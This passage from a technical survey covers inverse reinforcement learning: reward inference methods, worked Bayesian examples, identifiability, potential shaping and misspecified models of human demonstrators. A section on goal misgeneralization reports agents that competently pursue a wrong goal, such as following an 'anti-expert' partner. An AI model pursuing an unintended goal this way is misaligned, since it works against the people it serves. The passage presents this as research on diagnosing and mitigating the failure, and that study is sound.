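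Abbeel and Ng also compared their method with copying the expert, on a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, a few of which carried a reward. The copier repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert, and moved at random elsewhere. Reward inference came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than copying needed. But the comparison favored reward inference, because the program already knew how moves worked on the grid and its features were exactly the 64 regions that could hold a reward. The copier was also weak, since a neural network trained to copy the expert would generalize better than one that moves at random in every new cell.

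### Allowing for imperfect demonstrators

Many different mixtures of policies can produce the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng's method gives no reason to prefer one of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's totals, they take the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

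P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) lists the feature totals along the path, θ holds the weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by *e*, about 2.72. The model therefore allows for a demonstrator who sometimes takes a second-best route.

Learning means adjusting the weights until the recorded paths are as probable as possible. The adjustment to each weight is proportional to

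average total in the demonstrations − average total under the current model

If taxi drivers cover six miles of highway on an average trip and the current weights predict four, the program raises the weight on highway miles. Learning stops when the predicted averages match the drivers' averages. Listing every possible path would take far too long, so the program works backward from the destination one step at a time, much as a planning algorithm does.

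Ziebart and colleagues applied this to GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. Their map had over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described the types of road and turn on each route. They then predicted the routes of 7,403 other trips from the start and destination. On average, a model that simply chose the fastest route already matched 72.4 percent of the distance the driver actually took, and using the inferred preferences raised this to 78.8 percent. The share of trips on which the prediction matched at least 90 percent of the route rose from 43 to 53 percent.

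A later version, maximum causal entropy, correctly handles actions that have random results. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning at the time.

### Cup or bowl: a worked example

Ramachandran and Amir keep a probability for every candidate reward instead of settling on one. They model the person as a noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses better actions more often, but not always:

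P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(β × Q\*(s, a, R))

Q\* is the total reward after action *a* if the person acts optimally from then on. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a reward function given the demonstrations is

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₙ | sₙ, R)

The first factor, the prior, is the probability of R before the learner sees any demonstration. It can express a general expectation, such as that most states carry little or no reward. Under one such prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and its whole policy is known, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's method returns.

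To see the rule at work, put the cup at the right end of the counter and the bowl at the left end, with the gripper in between. The learner considers two goals, "cup" and "bowl", and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. A step toward the person's goal is worth 1 more than a step toward the other object, and β is 1. Someone who wants the cup then moves right with probability

P(right | cup) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73

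and someone who wants the bowl moves right with probability

P(right | bowl) = e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 1 / 3.72 = 0.27

The person moves right. Bayes' rule gives

P(cup | right) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73

The effect of further steps is easier to follow using odds, the probability of "cup" divided by the probability of "bowl". A step to the right is *e* times as likely under "cup" as under "bowl", so each step to the right multiplies the odds by *e*.

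| Steps toward the cup | Odds of "cup" to "bowl" | Belief in "cup" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 20.09 | 0.95 |

A slip doesn't ruin the inference. If the person takes three steps right and then one left, the last step divides the odds by *e* and belief falls back to 0.88. With a larger β, belief would move faster in both directions.

Now put the bowl back beside the cup, where it stood in the original demonstrations. A step to the right serves both goals, so it has the same probability under each, say 0.73:

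P(cup | right) = (0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.73) = 0.5

A step that is equally likely under both goals multiplies the odds by 1, so a belief of 0.5 stays at 0.5 after a hundred such steps or a hundred such demonstrations. A single step with the objects apart would change the belief more.

Ziebart and colleagues met the same situation on real roads when they used their model to infer a taxi's destination from the first part of its route. In one case there were five possible destinations and the taxi had headed west. That was a very inefficient way to reach the three eastern destinations, so their probabilities dropped. The route did little to separate the other two, so their relative probabilities depended mainly on how common each destination was.

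The robot still has to act on its belief. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss. After three steps toward the cup, the average gives the cup a weight of 0.95 and the bowl 0.05, so the robot goes to the cup. If the weights are 0.5 each, the robot has no reason to prefer either object once they are apart. But an engineer can see from the equal weights that the demonstrations didn't show which object was the goal, whereas a clone that relies on the bowl gives no such sign.

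In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method recovered the true rewards considerably more accurately than Ng and Russell's. The demonstrators were simulated agents that acted reasonably well but not optimally, which suits a method that allows for mistakes.

### What a reward adds, and what it costs

A robot with the right reward can plan for new layouts, as one did when it crossed a city on streets its expert never used. It can also recover from its own mistakes. If its gripper slips off a cup's handle, the cup is still the goal, so the robot plans another grasp from its hand's new position. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), even a slight change in how noisily the environment responds to actions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies.

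However, planning requires a model of the world. Ziebart and colleagues had a road map, but a robot arm in a kitchen needs some way to predict what happens when it pushes a cup. Without one, it has to try things out. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) identifies this as a difference from cloning, because a learner that has inferred a reward still has to interact with the environment to find a policy for it. The requirement is much easier to meet for language models, where the state is the text so far and an action adds to it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) surveys reward inference for language models.

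The learner also needs a list of features or goals that includes the right one. Suppose the person in the worked example was reaching for a sugar jar next to the cup. After three steps, the learner would still assign "cup" a probability of 0.95, because it considers only the cup and the bowl. With Abbeel and Ng's method, if the features can't quite express the reward, performance falls roughly in proportion to the mismatch.

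Every proposed reward requires a new round of planning. Ramachandran and Amir save time by changing the reward in small steps and adjusting the previous plan instead of starting over. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead proposes the values of actions and works out the reward from them, which takes much less computation per step.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid the separate search for a reward. They proved that inferring an unrestricted reward and then optimizing it leads to a policy that visits each combination of state and action as often as the demonstrator does. Their method aims for that match directly. A classifier D learns to give high scores to the robot's state-action pairs and low scores to the demonstrator's, by maximizing

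E[log D(s, a)] over the robot's behavior + E[log(1 − D(s, a))] over the demonstrations

The policy learns by reinforcement learning to minimize the same quantity, so it moves toward behavior that the classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. On a simulated humanoid, this matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while cloning never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance. On Reacher, another of the nine simulated tasks, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Adversarial imitation took about as much trial and error as training the expert from the true reward. It also gives up much of the advantage in new layouts. If training succeeds, the classifier scores the robot and the demonstrator alike, so its scores can't guide the robot when the cup moves.

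Recent theory helps to show when inferring a reward is worth the extra work. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a cloned policy that repeats the expert's actions in familiar states and acts at random in all others. In a new environment, this policy's behavior can become meaningless and may break constraints that didn't exist in the old one. A planner with an inferred reward can take the new constraints into account. Since many rewards fit the same behavior, the paper proposes planning with the average of a set of them, which resembles Ramachandran and Amir's rule. The cloned policy is a weak baseline, though, because a neural network wouldn't act at random in every unfamiliar state.

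Inferring a reward largely loses its advantage over cloning when the environment stays the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on how far a policy based on an inferred reward departs from the expert's behavior. As demonstrations accumulate, this bound shrinks at the same rate as the bound Foster and colleagues proved for cloning with a comparable set of features. Each bound is useful only if the model can represent the expert well, whether through a reward or, for cloning, through a policy. In a kitchen that never changes, the choice of method may therefore depend on whether it is simpler to represent the value of having a cup under the coffee machine or the movements that put it there.

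## Why do several intentions fit the same demonstrations?

A learner with enough recordings can know exactly how a demonstrator behaves in every situation that comes up and still not know what the demonstrator wants. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which already satisfied Ng and Russell's inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule this reward out, because someone indifferent to everything may act in any way. The noisily rational model does rule it out, because under that model an indifferent person would choose at random, and people reaching for a cup do not move at random.

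Amin and Singh regard the zero reward as a trivial problem. They regard the choice of units as trivial too, because doubling every reward, or adding 1 to each, changes no decision. They are concerned with cases where two rewards both fit the behavior in the environments observed so far but would lead to different behavior in some environment. They call this experimental unidentifiability.

### Moving reward between steps

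Rewards can differ a great deal and still agree on the best policy. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this change, called potential shaping, never alters which policies are optimal. Along any path, each step adds Φ(s′) and the next step subtracts it, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. If Φ is zero wherever the task ends, the total reward changes only by −Φ(first state), which is the same for every path from that state.

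Suppose the gripper is empty in state A, the gripper holds the cup in state B, and the cup is under the coffee machine in state C. Going from A through B to C earns a reward of 1, and going from A to a dead end earns 0. Let γ be 1, so that later rewards count in full, and let Φ be 5 at B and 0 everywhere else.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 5 − 0 = 5 |
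| B to C | 1 | 1 + 0 − 5 = −4 |
| A to the dead end | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |

Under both rewards, the route to C earns 1 in total and the dead end earns 0, so any number of demonstrations of the full route will fit both rewards.

If the robot is now allowed to halt at B, the two rewards lead to different plans. Under the original reward, halting there earns 0 and continuing earns 1. Under the shaped reward, halting earns 5 and continuing brings the total down to 1, so the best plan is to pick up the cup and stop. This doesn't contradict the proof, which requires Φ to be zero wherever the task can end, because the task could not end at B during the demonstrations. A preference for simple rewards would favor the original, but the engineer has to supply that preference because the recordings don't contain it.

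*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) calculates how much of the reward remains undetermined when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward consists of n × k numbers. The demonstrator's choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. For a room with 100 positions and four possible moves, perfect knowledge of the behavior provides 300 numbers, but the reward has 400. The missing 100 correspond to the value of each position, which is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from there on. The paper proves that for any guess at these values, exactly one reward explains the behavior. More recordings make the 300 numbers more precise but provide none of the missing 100. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this kind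 of result to continuous states and actions.

### When ambiguity does harm

A learner doesn't always need to know which reward is right. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call ambiguity unproblematic if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. They worked out what ambiguity about the reward remains for several kinds of data, even when the data is unlimited.

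| What the learner observes | What stays open |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisily rational demonstrator's choice probabilities in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Recordings of a noisily rational demonstrator | The same, plus the reward for steps that nobody can reach |
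| Recordings of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in visited states, and almost anything elsewhere |
| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of behavior | Only the reward for impossible steps |

A demonstrator who makes mistakes reveals more than a perfect one, who shows only that the second-best action is worse than the best. How often an imperfect demonstrator takes the second-best action also shows how much worse it is. But the learner can infer this only if the mistakes exactly follow the formula it assumes, and Skalse and colleagues note that mistakes in human demonstrations rarely do.

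If the robot will work in the same environment as the demonstrator, most of this ambiguity is harmless, because the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same optimal behavior. It can do harm in a different environment. Suppose a gripper drops the cup once in ten attempts. A reward of 1 for holding the cup and 0 for dropping it averages 0.9 per attempt. A reward of 0 for holding it and 9 for dropping it also averages 0.9, so no behavior with this gripper can show which one the demonstrator meant. Now suppose the robot can also use a second gripper that drops the cup half the time. This gripper averages 0.5 under the first reward and 4.5 under the second, so a robot with the second reward would choose the clumsier gripper.

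Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, the rewards that fit the old data can give that action any average value there. This requires a reward that can vary with the outcome. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, this freedom disappears, but potential shaping remains.

A real robot can sometimes detect when a harmless ambiguity becomes harmful. In *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, Franzese, Celemin and Kober showed a robot arm once how to put a black box on an orange box that sat on a green one. The target could have been a position relative to either the orange box or the green one. Their program keeps both possibilities and treats them as one while they give the same position. When a person moved the orange and green boxes apart, the program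 detected the conflict and could prompt for the right target.

Sometimes the rest of the demonstration shows what the demonstrator intended. When Franzese and colleagues had the robot arm reach for a cup on a coaster, the first movement could have been aimed at either object. The gripper then closed and carried the cup away. Franzese and colleagues built their program on the assumption that a robot has to grasp an object before moving it, so these later steps identified the cup as the target.

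If the learner has no one to ask, it can use the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations, but that average may be far from the reward the demonstrator had in mind.

### Changing the environment

A few demonstrations in a rearranged kitchen might help even if a hundred more in the same kitchen won't. In an example from Amin and Singh, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another square, *y*, has a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. Moving the walls separates these explanations. If the agent goes to *y* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, then *y* must have some reward, and the distances indicate how much.

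An experimenter who could design any environment would need very few environments. Amin and Singh's procedure first offers the agent choices between pairs of states until it has found the best and the worst. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

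Real experimenters can't make a corridor lead anywhere they like, so Amin and Singh also tested a program that could only move walls. The maze had 100 squares, one worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. Choosing further mazes to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible worked well.

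Cao and colleagues proved that watching two demonstrators with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant, provided that their environments differ sufficiently or that one demonstrator discounts the future more than the other. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how this can fail. If shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment gives the same altered reward as shaping it with another potential in the second, that altered reward fits both demonstrators.

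*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this condition into a test that a computer can run on the two environments before anyone gives a demonstration. Two environments on a grid of 100 squares passed the test as a pair. They differed only in how often a move went astray, which was 20 percent of the time in one and 40 percent in the other.

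Rolland and colleagues also found cases where no number of experts is enough to identify the true reward. Suppose the wind affects a robot's movements, but the robot can't affect the wind. The true reward might include a bonus for every moment of west wind. The robot collects this bonus whatever it does, so no behavior can reveal it, and no robot needs to know about it to act optimally. In a simulated windy grid, they inferred a reward from four experts who faced different winds. The reward was wrong, but planning with it gave the optimal policy under a new wind. They showed that the observed environments are sufficient for a new one exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of candidate rewards.

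A yes-or-no test can mislead, because two environments may differ just enough to pass it and still leave the reward estimate very uncertain. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead measures how much the environments differ, and proves that the inferred reward transfers better when they differ more.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) uses such measures to decide which demonstration to request next. The expert first demonstrates in each available environment. Once the program has a rough estimate of the reward, it keeps choosing the environment that would reveal most about the parts still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.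 The paper recommends it where changing the environment is easier than collecting a demonstration, as in a laboratory that can easily move an object or change its weight but needs a skilled operator for every recording. The method cannot infer any parts of the reward that don't affect behavior in any of the available environments.

Villin and colleagues assume that the learner knows the relevant features, and nearly all of these results rely on the assumption that it knows how the demonstrator's choices depend on the reward. A learner that doesn't know how choices depend on the reward may be unable to tell a preference from a mistake.

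### What the demonstrator avoided

Demonstrations show what a person did but seldom what the person was avoiding. Suppose a laptop sits at the far end of the kitchen counter, and nobody should carry coffee over it. The direct route from the cup to the coffee machine doesn't pass the laptop, so the cup never goes near it in any recording. The recordings fit both a reward with a penalty of 1,000 for crossing the laptop and a reward with no penalty. If someone later moves the coffee machine so that the direct route crosses the laptop, a learner that inferred the reward with no penalty will carry coffee over it.

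The theorem by Skalse and colleagues about recordings of an optimal demonstrator covers this case. The reward in states the demonstrator never visits can be almost anything, as long as going there doesn't become better than what the demonstrator did. A constraint therefore shows up in the recordings only if the demonstrator gave up some reward to obey it.

Even then, the trace gives only a minimum for the penalty on crossing the laptop. Suppose each second of travel carries a penalty of 1, the direct route crosses the laptop, and the person takes a detour that adds 2 seconds. If the person is acting optimally, the penalty for crossing must be at least 2, but 3 and 1,000 both fit. If the detour later adds 10 seconds, a robot that inferred a penalty of 3 will carry the coffee over the laptop. The person would have to demonstrate a longer detour to distinguish 3 from 1,000, and few people would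 think of doing so for a rule they consider obvious.

### Following the wrong partner

A learner that never infers a reward explicitly has the same problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a simulated world full of obstacles. The right order changed every time, and the agent didn't know it in advance. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, so the agent could follow the partner and remember the route after the partner disappeared.

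The agent was trained with reinforcement learning rather than by imitating recordings. It received a reward for reaching the correct next sphere, a penalty for reaching a wrong one, and nothing for following its partner, though following was a very good way to earn rewards. It could also observe the rewards it had just received.

Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still steered skillfully around the obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert, was penalized repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, a failure of skill that did much less harm.

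Under their definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when a system is capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behavior there doesn't fit the intended goal and does fit another goal that also fitted the training. The definition doesn't require the system to contain any representation of a goal, and unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, it isn't limited to reinforcement learning.

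Demonstrations can be ambiguous for the same reason rewards can. Shah and colleagues stress that the feedback in such cases is correct but fits several goals. In misspecification, the score itself is wrong, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur in the same system.

More varied training helped in the coin game, and it also helped when Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a world with monsters, where picking up a shield gave protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and in longer tests they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes switched to apples, because they had already experienced the period without monsters.

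It is hard to know what to vary in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met her friends in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants instead of finding out where she wants to meet, and nobody would have thought to include a pandemic in its training. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce this failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

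Later work has made the choice of training situations more systematic. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that it helps to select situations by regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret wherever that goal conflicts with the intended one, so it gets more training in those situations.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied which of the possible goals an agent learns. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes. Some learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and others learned a second one afterwards. Then they put two objects in a maze, often ones the agent had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice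 in about 90 percent of the pairs held back for testing. Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, although the training objective favored neither.

Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature. These agents were small networks that learned from rewards in toy mazes, but many robots are now trained in a similar sequence, first on general data and then on one person's demonstrations. If the effect carries over, two robots could learn different goals from the same demonstrations because their earlier training differed.

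## What must the learner assume about the person demonstrating?

To infer what someone wants from their behavior, an observer needs some idea of how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) illustrates this with a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Most observers know that people underestimate how long work takes, so they conclude that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumed that people always get roughly what they aim for would conclude that the student wanted to work late for the deadline and then miss it.

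Inverse reinforcement learning also requires an assumption about the demonstrator, usually that they are optimal or that they are noisily rational, meaning they make occasional random mistakes. Neither assumption fits a person who makes the same mistake every time.

### Wanting the cup, or hating it and planning badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants, and the planner *p* is whatever turns wants into behavior, including all the person's biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy:

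π = p(R)

Suppose a person in the kitchen always reaches for the cup. Holding the cup might be worth 1 to them and they always choose the best action available, or it might be worth −1 and they always choose the worst. Both explanations predict the same movements in every possible kitchen. Rearranging the counter can therefore show whether the cup or the bowl matters to them, but not which of these two explanations is correct.

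Two opposite rewards can explain any person's behavior equally well. If a planner *p* produces the behavior from a reward R, then a second planner that flips the sign of its reward and then runs *p* produces exactly the same behavior from −R. Any other reward also fits if the planner ignores it and always produces the observed behavior.

Scientists usually reject explanations like "the demonstrator wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans terribly" because simpler ones are available. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By that measure, this explanation is about as simple as the truth, because flipping the signs of the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions.

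The simplest explanations of a person's behavior are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Running an explanation's planner on its reward produces the behavior, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. The absurd explanation contains little beyond that description. A realistic one also has to record how biased the person is in each situation, which probably makes it longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but don't prove it, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language.

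"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people tend to want or what counts as reasonable behavior. The learner can't get these from observation alone. People often agree about each other's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

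### How far do modest assumptions go?

A modest assumption may be enough to rule out the person who hates cups. Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the reward in some of the tasks.

One method trains a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, which takes a map and a reward and outputs behavior. To infer an unknown reward, the method adjusts the reward until the network's output matches what the demonstrator did. A version that assumes the demonstrator is near-optimal first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real demonstrator.

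The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on random 14-by-14 grids. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half of the 12 kinds also acted with random noise. The table shows the reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
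| The demonstrator is optimal | 67.0 |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7 |
| Learned planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4 |
| Learned planner, with known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, with neither | 2.6 |

Learning the demonstrator's planner worked better than either fixed assumption. But when the learner had neither a near-optimal start nor known rewards, this approach failed almost completely, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest.

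The learned planner was also only an approximation. Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning formula that treats the demonstrator as close to optimal. On the six demonstrators without random noise, this scored between 87.5 and 98.9 percent and beat both learned versions every time, even though five of the six were biased. It did badly on most of the noisy demonstrators, scoring under 9 percent on two. So an exact but slightly wrong model can be better than a flexible one if its errors are harmless. Each learner in these tests had 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid, far more than any household could provide.

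### One slip toward the bowl

The noisily rational model has its own adjustable assumption, the person's reliability β. Take the earlier example with the cup and the bowl at opposite ends of the counter, where the learner starts with a belief of 0.5 in each goal. This time the person wants the cup, but their hand slips and the first step goes toward the bowl. Bayes' rule then gives

P(bowl | step toward the bowl) = e^β / (e^β + 1)

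With β = 1, this is 0.73, as before. With β = 5, it is 148.4 / 149.4 = 0.993.

The difference matters if the robot can ask a question. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1 and fetching the wrong object a penalty of 10. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.73 to the person wanting the bowl, fetching it has an expected penalty of 10 × 0.27 = 2.7, so the robot should ask. At 0.993, the expected penalty is 0.07, so it should fetch the bowl without asking.

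If the person's true β is 1, they step the wrong way 27 percent of the time, so in about 18 percent of three-step demonstrations most of the steps go toward the bowl. After such a demonstration, a learner that assumes β = 5 will be at least 99.3 percent sure of the wrong goal. Assuming too low a β is less dangerous, but the learner stays unsure for longer and needs more demonstrations or questions.

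With enough data, a wrong β does much less harm. In this example the person steps toward the cup more often than away from it, so the learner eventually settles on the cup whatever β it assumes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this more generally for a learner that knows the person's exact choice probabilities and can consider any reward. If the person steps toward the cup 73 percent of the time, a learner with β = 1 infers that such a step is worth 1 more than the alternative, while a learner with β = 5 infers that it is worth 0.2 more. The larger β shrinks all the rewards by the same factor, so the ranking of possible behaviors stays the same.

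They also compared the noisily rational model with the assumption of perfect optimality, which tolerates no error in the model of the person. The noisily rational model still identifies the best behavior for any demonstrator who picks the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. This condition excludes people with a systematic bias, who may pick a worse action most of the time.

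### Small errors in the model of the person

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a learner with a nearly right model infers a nearly right reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports both discouraging and encouraging results on this question.

In the worst case, for tasks with continuous actions, any error in the learner's model of the person, however small, can lead it to infer a badly wrong reward, whatever the recordings contain. Suppose people with one particular goal are unusually likely to make exactly the movement in the recording. The movement is then strong evidence of that goal, but a learner that doesn't know about this tendency infers a different one. The tendency covers only a tiny range of movements, so the model is still almost perfect for all the others. Hong and colleagues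 consider such a person unlikely, because the tendency would have to coincide exactly with the recorded movements.

The encouraging answer requires that the person respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. The average squared error in the reward parameters θ is then at most proportional to the error in the model:

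average of ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant *c* is larger when the action probabilities respond more sharply to the reward. So when the condition holds, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller maximum error, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where it fails.

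For a person who is too short-sighted, D is at most a multiple of the error in the discount rate γ, the factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. This multiple can be so large that the bound is useless. With five actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount rates of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound on D is 500.

Hong and colleagues' experiments were more reassuring. They simulated short-sighted and overconfident demonstrators on small grids, and demonstrators who misjudged their engines in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Small errors in the learner's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the reward it inferred. They then recorded 10 people playing the game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed near-optimal play got the landing target wrong. This error shrank steadily as the researchers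 mixed more of the players' real behavior into the learner's model. The reward in this test was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which left little room for the ambiguity that affects richer rewards.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error, because rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the cup are nearly equal but lead to opposite behavior. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance between 0 and 1 that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They proved that any error in the assumed discount rate, however small, can lead to a reward error of at least 0.5 on this measure, which they consider very large.

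The cause is potential shaping, which leaves the best behavior unchanged only if it uses the right discount rate. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.99 can't rule out any reward that differs from its best guess by

0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the person's true rate is 0.98, this is no longer harmless, because it equals

[0.98 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is still harmless shaping, but the last term is a real bonus for arriving in state s′. If Φ is 1,000 beside the bowl and zero elsewhere, the robot gets a bonus of 10 every time it reaches the bowl. Reducing the error in the discount rate doesn't solve the problem, because a larger Φ can produce the same bonus. The same problem occurs when the learner is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions.

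This result is also a worst case. The data alone can't exclude the strange reward, but a learner that favors small or simple rewards probably wouldn't pick it. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the candidate rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. In the landing game, the candidates were just the possible positions of one landing pad, which helps explain why small errors did so little damage there.

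Bias can even help a learner that models it correctly. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person standing near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes in opposite directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows the learner which reward is larger. But treating a biased person as merely noisy harmed the inference far more than the bias itself did.

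### People who learn, change their minds or know more

Most methods assume that the demonstrator behaves the same way throughout. But someone who has never steered a robot arm will improve from one demonstration to the next. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such demonstrators on a small grid with 25 possible rewards, so the learner initially gave the true reward a probability of 4 percent. After 181 demonstrations, a learner that assumed the demonstrator's behavior wasn't changing still gave the true reward barely more than 4 percent.

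A learner that allowed for the demonstrator's improvement did much better than one that didn't, even if it was wrong about the details of how the demonstrator learned. Sometimes it could infer more from a beginner than from an expert. In one example, a person chooses between two buttons, each equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. An expert knows the choice makes no difference, so the expert's choices don't show which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. Ignoring improvement did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

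A person may also change goals partway through a task. Someone clearing a table might start with the red block and then go for the blue one. In *IDIL*, Seo and Unhelkar (2024) use "intent" to mean the person's current subgoal rather than the whole task the person wants to convey. Their method alternates between estimating the sequence of intents behind each recording and using those estimates to update its model of how people act under each intent and when they switch.

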